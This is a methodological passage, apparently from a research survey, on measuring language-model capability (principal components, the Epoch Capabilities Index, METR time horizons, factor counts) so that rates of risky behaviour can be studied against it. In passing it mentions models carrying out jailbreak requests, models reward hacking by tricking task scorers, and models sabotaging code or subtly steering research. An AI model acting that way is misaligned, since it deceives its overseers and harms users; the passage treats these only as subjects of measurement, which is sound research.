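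The jailbreak results support the objection most strongly, because their correlation with capability depends on the models tested as well as on the benchmark. Among base models, the more capable ones are much more likely to carry out the harmful request, perhaps because the weak ones can't write a usable answer. Among chat models, the correlation is less than half as large. Refusal training is a likely reason, and a different training recipe could change the correlation again.

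This is good enough for auditing a safety benchmark against current models. It supports forecasts less well, because a forecast has to assume that developers will keep combining capability and safety training as they have so far.

### Predicting later abilities from three components

After the first component, PCA produces others that each capture as much of the remaining variance as possible. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used three components to predict how well stronger models would do on difficult tasks. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training compute. Researchers usually have to fit a separate one for each model family, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with components calculated from public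 benchmark scores, which put all the families on the same scales.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collects scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models in 21 families. The first principal component explains nearly 80% of the variance and is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming. The three together explain about 97% of the variance. Within each family, the first component rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

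A logistic curve then links the components $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ to the score on a new task:

$$\text{predicted score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b_1S_1+b_2S_2+b_3S_3)}}$$

In their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, on which earlier studies had seen models jump from guessing to competence. With enough models plotted, the jump became a smooth S-curve, which the components predicted much better than training compute did. When fitted to weaker models, the method also predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks.

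Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before the next generation of models came out. By September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were generally accurate, and again more accurate than forecasts based on compute. Some were wrong, though. For example, the curve did not match the stronger models' results on a task of writing words in phonetic symbols.

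A researcher could put a rate of risky behaviour on the left-hand side of the same equation. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict abilities, and it might not forecast propensities as well, because a change in safety training can alter a propensity without affecting any benchmark score. The weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ also differ for every outcome, so each behaviour would again have its own horizontal axis. That doesn't matter for forecasting, but a study that needs a single capability measure can't use this method.

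The extra components also require more data. The curve has four numbers to estimate, which is a lot for a study of 15 or 20 models. Choosing the models well helps. Ruan and colleagues searched for the combination of model families whose component scores would give the smallest expected prediction error. Twelve models chosen this way reproduced the main trends from all 47, while random selections did much worse.

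### Choosing the benchmarks

The battery must exclude the outcome and any measure closely related to it. Suppose three capability tests correlate at 0.5 with one another and a safety benchmark correlates at 0.3 with each of them. The safety benchmark's correlation with the first component of the three tests is 0.37, which is below the 40% threshold. If the researcher adds the benchmark to the battery, its correlation with the new first component is 0.58, well above the threshold, because the component now includes it.

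Ruan and colleagues removed GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from their battery before predicting results on arithmetic. They kept TruthfulQA, which did not harm their predictions of arithmetic or agent skills but would make the same components unsuitable for a study of truthfulness. Wang and colleagues ran PCA on a mixed set of capability and safety scores, and the first component explained 48.7% of the variance. They rightly used it only to describe their sample, since a regression of safety on that component would include safety scores in both variables.

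Balance between fields also matters, because PCA gives more weight to fields with more tests. If a battery has four maths tests and two coding tests, with correlations of 0.9 within each field and 0.4 between fields, a plain average gives maths two-thirds of the total weight, and the first component gives it three-quarters. Averaging the tests within each field before running PCA prevents this.

Benchmarks also have to be hard enough to separate the models in the sample. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 100% on COPA and 95.8% on PIQA, so their battery would separate few of today's leading models. Zhu's battery is a better template for a current study. It comes from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026 and includes GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, research-level physics and coding problems, and several tests of agents doing office or terminal work. One organisation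 ran all the tests under the same procedure, which avoids mixing figures reported by different developers.

### Choosing the models and preparing the scores

The component depends on the sample of models as much as on the battery of benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues left out one developer's models at a time, the share of variance explained by their first component ranged from 38.4% to 52.7%, and the component itself changed when they left out Meta's models. Researchers can run the same check on a capability battery by leaving out each developer's models in turn, recalculating the scores, and seeing whether the remaining models keep their order.

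Many current models have reasoning settings that control how much they work through a problem before answering. Zhu gives each setting its own row. Using one row per model instead reduces the number of rows from 96 to 89 and raises the first factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 90.2%. A study of risky behaviour can include two rows for a model tested at two settings, as long as each row pairs behaviour and capability measured at the same setting. But both rows reflect mostly the same training, so they shouldn't count as two independent models.

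The log-odds conversion that spreads out scores near the maximum can also allow for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Kearns uses this version:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \ln\frac{B-g}{1-B}$$

Here $B$ is the share of correct answers and $g$ is the share expected from guessing. On a test with four options, the formula makes the step from 90% to 95% about twice as large as the step from 40% to 45%. It gives no usable value for a perfect score, or for one at or below the guessing level, so the researcher has to set limits in advance. In Zhu's data, the log-odds conversion raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%, and replacing scores with ranks raised it to 94.5%. Much of the apparent disagreement between the benchmarks was therefore due to their different scales.

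Ruan and colleagues centred their scores but didn't divide by the standard deviation, because nearly all the scores already ran from 0 to 1. This gives more influence to benchmarks with a wide spread. In their table, HellaSwag scores range from 27% to 89%, while TruthfulQA scores range only from 32% to 60%. Dividing and not dividing are both defensible, but a study that adds models later must keep the original means, standard deviations and weights, or the old models' scores will change.

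Gaps in the table are the hardest problem, because PCA needs a score in every cell. If the gaps are few and look random, dropping the incomplete rows does little harm. Kearns dropped 181 of 4,576 models after checking that the missing results were unrelated to size, date or overall performance. Ruan and colleagues, who were missing less than 1% of their scores, filled each gap with the benchmark's average, ran PCA, replaced the filled-in values with the ones the first component implied, and repeated the last two steps until the values stopped changing. With many gaps, this procedure would exaggerate the common factor, because every filled-in score fits that factor exactly.

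If each correlation is calculated using only the models that have both scores, no data has to be invented, but some correlations may rest on very few models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* accepts pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common and reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and MMLU-Pro. If that correlation were based on five models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to +0.89.

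Zhu set rules for coverage before looking at any scores. A benchmark needed results for at least 60 models, and a model needed results on at least eight of the 13 benchmarks that passed. Of 548 configurations, 421 qualified, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in the final battery. Most of this drop came from the newer agent tests, which Artificial Analysis had run on far fewer models. Zhu limits the conclusions to those 96 configurations, and a study of risky behaviour that used only configurations with a score on every benchmark would have to limit its conclusions in the same way.

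## Stitched indices and time horizons

Few pairs of models have been tested on all the same benchmarks, so a method that needs every model's score on every benchmark has to leave out many models. A stitched index can use incomplete data because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. A time horizon also puts models and tasks on one scale, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it.

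### How the Epoch index links models

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C-D)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If the slope is steep, scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. The log-odds of the score are $\alpha(C-D)$, so small examples are easy to solve by hand.

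| Invented model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | no score |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| Newer | no score | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1. On the easy benchmark, the log-odds are 0 for the older model and 2 for the middle one, so the middle model is 2 units more capable. On the hard benchmark, they are −1 for the middle model and +1 for the newer one, so the newer model is 2 units more capable than the middle one. The newer model is therefore 4 units above the older one, although they share no test. The hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one, because the middle model's log-odds are 2 on the easy benchmark and −1 on the hard one. The older model should get about 5% on the hard benchmark, and the newer one about 98% on the easy one.

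This comparison of the older and newer models depends entirely on the middle model. If leaked questions had raised its score on the hard benchmark to 50%, the newer model would be only 3 units above the older one. A single linking model is also not enough to estimate the benchmarks' slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, the middle and newer models would be 1 unit apart instead of 2, and the total distance would again be 3 units.

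Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty on large values. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. To get a single solution, they gave the common-sense test WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

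According to Epoch AI, the public index uses 41 benchmarks. It also has different reference points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Each model needs at least four benchmark scores. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. A study should take all its ECI scores from one download and report the download date.

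Each error bar in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how far Ho and colleagues could move one model's capability from its fitted value before the total error of the fit rose by 5%. The bars are not confidence intervals, and they don't show how much a score would change with a different choice of benchmarks. The code is public, so a researcher can measure that change by refitting the index many times on random selections of benchmarks.

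Four benchmark scores give only a rough estimate of a model's ECI. Suppose each ECI point adds two percentage points to a model's expected score on a benchmark, and its actual scores typically differ from the expected scores by ten percentage points. One benchmark then gives the model's ECI to within about 5 points, four benchmarks to within 2.5 and 16 to within 1.25, provided that the errors are independent. Scores close to 0% or 100% help less, because expected scores change little with ECI there. Epoch requires at least two scores between 5% and 95% for its separate indices of maths and software skill, and a study could apply the same rule to the general index.

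### How well one number predicts the scores

A single index captures only part of the variation in benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues report an average $R^2$ (the share of variance that the predictions account for) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They used the same scores to fit the index, so these figures show how well it fits existing scores, not how well it forecasts new ones.

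Some of the prediction errors show a pattern by developer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. This matters when comparing how different developers' models sabotage code, because models with equal ECI scores can differ in the programming skill that sabotage requires. Epoch's software index suits such a study better but is less suitable for comparing several behaviours on one axis.

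A high ECI score doesn't guarantee good practical work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Time horizons are a harder test, because they come from a separate set of tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models with both measures, then checked it on the rest. The $R^2$ was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but with at most 13 models each. The line gives

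$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

The formula gives GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, a time horizon of about 4 minutes, the same as METR's estimate. It gives GPT-5 at its high setting, with a capability of 2.65, about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in capability. That is roughly 5 ECI points on the public scale, which matches the figure Epoch gave when it launched the index.

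### How METR times tasks and fits the 50% point

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. The later suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR times these tasks. Skilled contractors usually make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For example, if two attempts succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

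The contractors come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With $p$ for the probability of success and $t$ for the human time in minutes, the curve is

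$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t, \qquad h_{50} = 2^{a/b}$$

The second formula gives the 50% horizon, the task length at which the log-odds are zero. For a model with $a = 4.2$ and $b = 0.6$, the horizon is $2^7$, or 128 minutes. The same curve predicts a 35% chance of success on tasks twice as long and an 80% chance on tasks of 26 minutes. The equation has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by how long people take instead of inferring it from the models' scores, which gives the scale a meaningful unit.

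A model can always succeed on some tasks at its 50% horizon and always fail on others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This measure has a further problem in studies of cheating, because it partly reflects the cheating itself. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, in which a model tricks the scorer instead of doing the task, and human reviewers rescore runs where necessary. If reviewers rescore a cheating run as a failure, a model that cheats often will have a shorter horizon than an equally skilled honest one. Leaving the run as a success would instead lengthen the cheating model's horizon.

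### Wide intervals and a suite that ran out

The 50% point is easiest to estimate when a model fails many tasks longer than its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 did not fail many such tasks. The suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

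In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Choices in the analysis also mattered more by then. METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. An error like that changes the distances between old and new models, so it doesn't cancel out in a regression.

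A model's 50% horizon can fall when its performance improves. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an August 2026 essay by Gregory Lewis, reports that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter. The fitted curve becomes steeper to match the near-perfect results on short tasks, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Giving every model the same slope $b$ largely removes this quirk, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also predicts held-out results better on nearly all their tests.

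*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, extends the measurements. The new suite has much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A study of misconduct that takes judgement, such as subtly steering a research project, could therefore overestimate the relevant skill if it relied on a horizon from automatically scored tasks.

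The human timings are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) included the uncertainty in these timings when estimating the horizons, which made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. Accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore much less reliable for describing a single model than for measuring how far apart models are, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their ratios.

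### Why studies take the logarithm

That is one reason to use logarithms, since on a log scale a common factor shifts every model by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged. Another is the wide range of horizons. GPT-4's horizon is 4 minutes, and METR measured 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, the gap between the two Claude models is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon. In a regression on minutes, most of the sample would be bunched near zero and the few longest horizons would determine the line. In logarithms, Opus 4.5 is 6.2 doublings above GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 is another 1.3 above that.

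Equal steps in the logarithm still aren't equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 models and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, replacing $\log_2 t$ in the formula with one flexible curve for all the models. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so for an AI model a 30-minute task is only slightly harder than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a study includes many older models in that flat region, a regression on log horizon will make small differences in ability look large.

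### The interval-scale objection

Nguyen and Fithian's correction makes the steps equal in difficulty for AI models. Lewis argues that no correction can make them equal in capability. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, one unit represents the same amount at every point. To get such a scale for AI, researchers would need an exact relationship between test scores and whatever the tests measure, and another between that and the capability they care about. A loose relationship is enough to say which model is better, but not by how much. Someone who gets six maths questions right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better.

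The spacing of ECI scores comes from the choice of a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% takes 2.0 units of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes another 1.9. If the score instead rose in a straight line with capability between 0% and 100%, the second step would be about a quarter of the first. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, and Lewis notes that the two fitted the data almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.864 and 0.868. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

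Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a ten-point increase is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI. Lewis accepts the second claim but thinks the first is true only by stipulation.

Time horizons have a real unit and a true zero, but the objection still applies to them. Lewis suggests that human working time may grow exponentially with difficulty, as when a problem takes an expert an hour and a beginner weeks. Exponential growth in horizons would then be compatible with steady growth in ability. Hours are a sound measure of human time, but we can't tell from the data whether twice the hours means twice the capability.

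The objection has limits, because data can sometimes favour one curve over another. Chess ratings, for example, switched from the normal to the logistic curve because the logistic better predicted how often weaker players win. Current AI benchmark results are too noisy near 0% and 100%, where the curves differ most, to show which fits better. Better data might settle the first of Lewis's two steps, from scores to what the tests measure, but it wouldn't help with the second.

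### Claims that depend on the spacing

Suppose three models score 130, 140 and 150 on the ECI and misbehave in 10%, 20% and 40% of episodes. The rate seems to accelerate, rising by one percentage point per ECI point in the first interval and by two in the second. But if the second interval represents twice as much capability as the first, the rates form a straight line. A finding that risky behaviour "takes off" above some level of capability therefore depends on how the scale spaces its scores as much as on the models. The size of a slope also depends on this spacing.

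Claims about accelerating capability have the same weakness, and one of them now matters for safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy has a threshold for capabilities advancing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. METR charted Anthropic's own version of the ECI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. A ratio of two slopes means little unless points at the top of the index represent as much capability as points lower down. If they represented half as much, a doubled slope would reflect no acceleration in capability.

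The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart and finds that it fits a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much the conclusion depends on the index.

Both the ECI and time horizons show faster progress from about 2024, but their errors may not be independent, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Lewis notes that reasoning models arrived then, along with many new benchmarks of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, whose slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. METR's suite similarly joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones. These changes could explain the speed-up on both scales, though Lewis calls this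 explanation far from conclusive. But Epoch AI also found the speed-up in three measures concentrated in programming and maths, and not in a fourth, WeirdML, which had too little early data to rule it out. Ho and colleagues' method for detecting acceleration also gave false positives in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration.

### Order and prediction within the observed range

The ranking of models by time horizon is much more reliable than the horizon values themselves. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of maths and programming puzzles, includes two analyses of how models' success falls as the time humans need increases. One uses a logistic curve and the other an exponential curve. The analyses give different horizons but very similar rankings. A Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so stretching the scale can't affect it.

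Stretching parts of the index can reverse the direction of a fitted line. Take four models with ECI scores of 130, 135, 140 and 145 and misbehaviour rates of 10%, 40%, 50% and 20%. The slope is +0.8 percentage points per ECI point. Moving the top-scoring model from 145 to 175 leaves the order unchanged but turns the slope to −0.16, while the Spearman correlation stays at +0.4. The slope is certain to keep its direction under any stretching only when the rate rises at every step or falls at every step. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and their own ranks, so real distortions this large are unlikely across the whole index, and regression usually tolerates milder ones. In a small sample with one model far ahead of the rest, it's worth running the regression on ranks as well.

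Prediction also works reasonably well between models that a study has already tested. In the earlier example, a model with an ECI of 145 falls between one that misbehaves in 20% of episodes and one that misbehaves in 40%. If the rate changes smoothly, a prediction between those two rates is sensible however the scale is stretched. No tested model scores above 170, so a prediction for a model at 170 depends entirely on how the line continues.

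Time horizons forecast by such a continuation can be much longer than the practical tasks that models complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with the lengths of real research tasks that models completed inside two companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap arises because real work is messy in ways that METR's tasks mostly aren't, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the conversion formula is wrong. A forecast of risky behaviour in deployed agents would be affected by both the messiness of real work and any error in the conversion.

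## How many dimensions capability has, and what a general factor means

A common factor, a stitched index and a time horizon all describe a model's capability with one number. One number is enough if models rank in the same order on every skill. But if models have different strengths, two with the same score can differ in the skill that a particular kind of misconduct requires. Researchers have counted the dimensions in benchmark scores many times, and their answers range from one to eight.

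### Rules for counting factors

PCA produces as many components as there are benchmarks, so a researcher has to decide which to keep. The two most common rules use eigenvalues. A component's eigenvalue is the variance of the models' scores on it, and the eigenvalues for 12 standardised benchmarks add up to 12.

Under the Kaiser rule, the researcher keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a useful component should account for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues with those from many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table. The researcher keeps the first component if its eigenvalue is higher than the first eigenvalue in, say, 95% of the random tables. The second component is then tested against the second eigenvalue of each random table, and so on until a component fails.

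In Zhu's battery of 12 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random tables. The second is 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Both rules therefore indicate one factor.

The result of a parallel analysis depends on how many models are in the table. Suppose a battery has two maths tests and two coding tests, with correlations of 0.9 within each subject and 0.4 between subjects. The eigenvalues are 2.7, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second component separates maths from coding. The Kaiser rule keeps this component. Parallel analysis drops it with 30 models, because random tables of that size often have a second eigenvalue above 1.1, but keeps it with 1,000 models, because random tables of that size almost never do.

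For random numbers in a table of $n$ models and $k$ benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

$$\left(1+\sqrt{k/n}\right)^2$$

This gives 1.8 for Zhu's 96 rows and 12 benchmarks, 3.4 for 60 models and 44 benchmarks, and only 1.1 for 4,395 models and 19 benchmarks.

### Counts from one to eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpret as reasoning, comprehension of a given text, and language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text). The factors together explain 82% of the variance and correlate with one another at 0.22 to 0.51. With so few models the fit is poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is acceptable. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also found three factors.

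In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in 60 models' scores on 44 tasks. The factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost the same preference rating, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different profiles across the eight factors.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) covers 591 language models and 12 tests. Based on a theory of human intelligence, Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four narrower ones beneath it. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a statistical model with only one factor fitted poorly, at 0.81 on a similar index. Their final statistical model has a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance and one weaker factor that the knowledge and reading tests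 share.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one factor in 156 models' scores on ten current benchmarks. The factor accounts for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loads on it above 0.76.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Counting rule | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method, which weighs fit against simplicity | 3 |
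| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser rule, plus a target of 85% of the variance | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis and Kaiser rule | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then tests of fit | 1, plus a weaker one |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half the variance in the data behind the ECI. A second component is of borderline significance in a parallel analysis. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office work as agents but weak at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that score highest on this second component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in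 missing scores from the most similar models, which for a Claude model are often other Claude models, so this may have exaggerated what Claude models have in common.

A 2026 extension of the ECI gives each model four scores, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out results better than a single scale does. But the available results fill only 6% of its table of scores, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new model probably improves on the previous one in its family. The extension also includes people as test-takers, which accounts for some of the need for extra axes. Most people find the puzzles easy and graduate science hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, and a single scale can't represent both.

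### Why the counts differ

The choice of rule explains part of the difference. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues exceed 1. The Kaiser rule is therefore likely to keep some factors that reflect only noise in a table the size of the one Maimon and colleagues used, and their 85% target can add more. They describe their choice of eight factors as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and don't claim it is the one correct number.

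Parallel analysis can miss real factors when the first one is very strong. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of a total of 12, which leaves 2.47 for the other 11 components. The second component would need an eigenvalue of 1.57, nearly two-thirds of that remainder, to count as a factor. Ilić and Gignac's data show the same problem, since parallel analysis indicated one factor but tests of fit supported more. They cite simulations in which parallel analysis gave the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

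Kearns's sample of 4,395 models, by contrast, is large enough to reveal factors far too small to find in a sample of 29. So although Kearns found five factors and Zhu found one, Kearns's models don't necessarily differ in more ways.

The choice of benchmarks also affects which factors appear. Burnell and colleagues' battery includes four tests of next-word prediction, which form most of one factor, and a battery without such tests can't show that factor. Near-duplicate tests can create a factor of their own. In Ilić and Gignac's data, two history tests correlate at 0.97, and three composites of other school and professional subjects correlate at 0.98 or more. The knowledge and reading factor includes all five.

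An unusual test may reveal a dimension that the standard benchmarks leave out. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to +0.68, so this is only weak evidence of a separate dimension.

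Capability looks more one-dimensional when the models in a sample differ more in general capability. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of general capability and an unrelated skill specific to that benchmark, which has a standard deviation of 10 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 20 points across the sample, two benchmarks correlate at 400 divided by 500, or 0.8. Among models from a single season, that standard deviation might be only 5 points, which would lower the correlation to 25 divided by 125, or 0.2. Epoch AI makes this point about its own table of benchmark correlations, where the median is 0.73. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart rank similarly on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other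 tests.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This drop would be important if it held up, but the later figure comes from four models and four benchmarks. In a table that small, the first component would typically account for about 60% of the variance even if the numbers were random.

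Tests of different difficulty can look like tests of different abilities. Suppose five models score 50%, 80%, 95%, 98% and 99% on an easy test and 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50% on a hard one. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the Pearson correlation between the scores is only 0.59, because the easy test spreads out the weak models and the hard test spreads out the strong ones. A factor analysis might produce separate "easy" and "hard" ability factors. Converting the scores to log-odds raises the correlation to 0.96.

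### One factor, but better predictions from three

Zhu asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or the tasks of an office agent, measure something that other benchmarks don't. The four economic benchmarks in the battery don't form a factor of their own under the counting rule that Zhu fixed in advance. They load together on one factor only if the analysis extracts three factors, which neither rule supports.

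A prediction test gave a different result. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other 11 benchmarks, fitting on four-fifths of the configurations and testing on the rest.

| Predictor | Share of variance explained in held-out economic scores |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Plain mean of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |

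Three factors predict better than the plain mean, so the battery contains some information that a single number leaves out. The gain is small, at 0.037 in mean squared error (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where the scores have a variance of about 1. It averages 0.048 on the eight non-economic benchmarks, so it reflects the battery as a whole more than office work in particular. Each test on an economic benchmark kept the other three as predictors, and withholding all four together would have been a harder test.

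The result holds for ridge regression and elastic net, two forms of linear regression that keep the weights small. But with random forests and gradient boosting, which predict by repeatedly splitting the data into groups, three factors do worse than the plain mean on all four economic benchmarks. The random forest's error roughly doubles. The linear result deserves more weight because the linear methods fit these data better and 96 rows are few for a method that splits them into groups.

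The counting rule and the prediction test are compatible, because a second factor can be too weak to pass parallel analysis in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly. The prediction test is more relevant to a study of risky behaviour. A researcher can predict the behaviour rates of held-out models from one index, then from several factors, and see whether the extra factors help, though in a small study they often won't.

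Ilić and Gignac estimate that the general factor accounts for 94% of the variance in a simple total of the 12 scores, so a researcher who only needs to rank very different models loses little by using such a total.

### Why the first factor alone predicted so badly

The 11% in Zhu's table is surprising, because if one factor dominates the battery, that factor's scores should predict about as well as the plain mean. Zhu doesn't explain the gap, but the scoring formula in an appendix suggests that it comes from rotation combined with the way the scores are calculated.

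Zhu extracts three factors and then rotates them, redrawing the axes so that each benchmark relates mainly to one factor. This rotation allows the factors to correlate. General capability is then what the three factors have in common, as shown by their correlations, rather than a separate factor. Two of those correlations are about 0.7 after adjustment for release date.

For the prediction test, Zhu calculates scores with a formula suited to uncorrelated factors. When the factors do correlate, this formula strips out the part they share. With two factors $f_1$ and $f_2$ that have a correlation of $\rho$, the first score becomes

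$$\frac{f_1-\rho f_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

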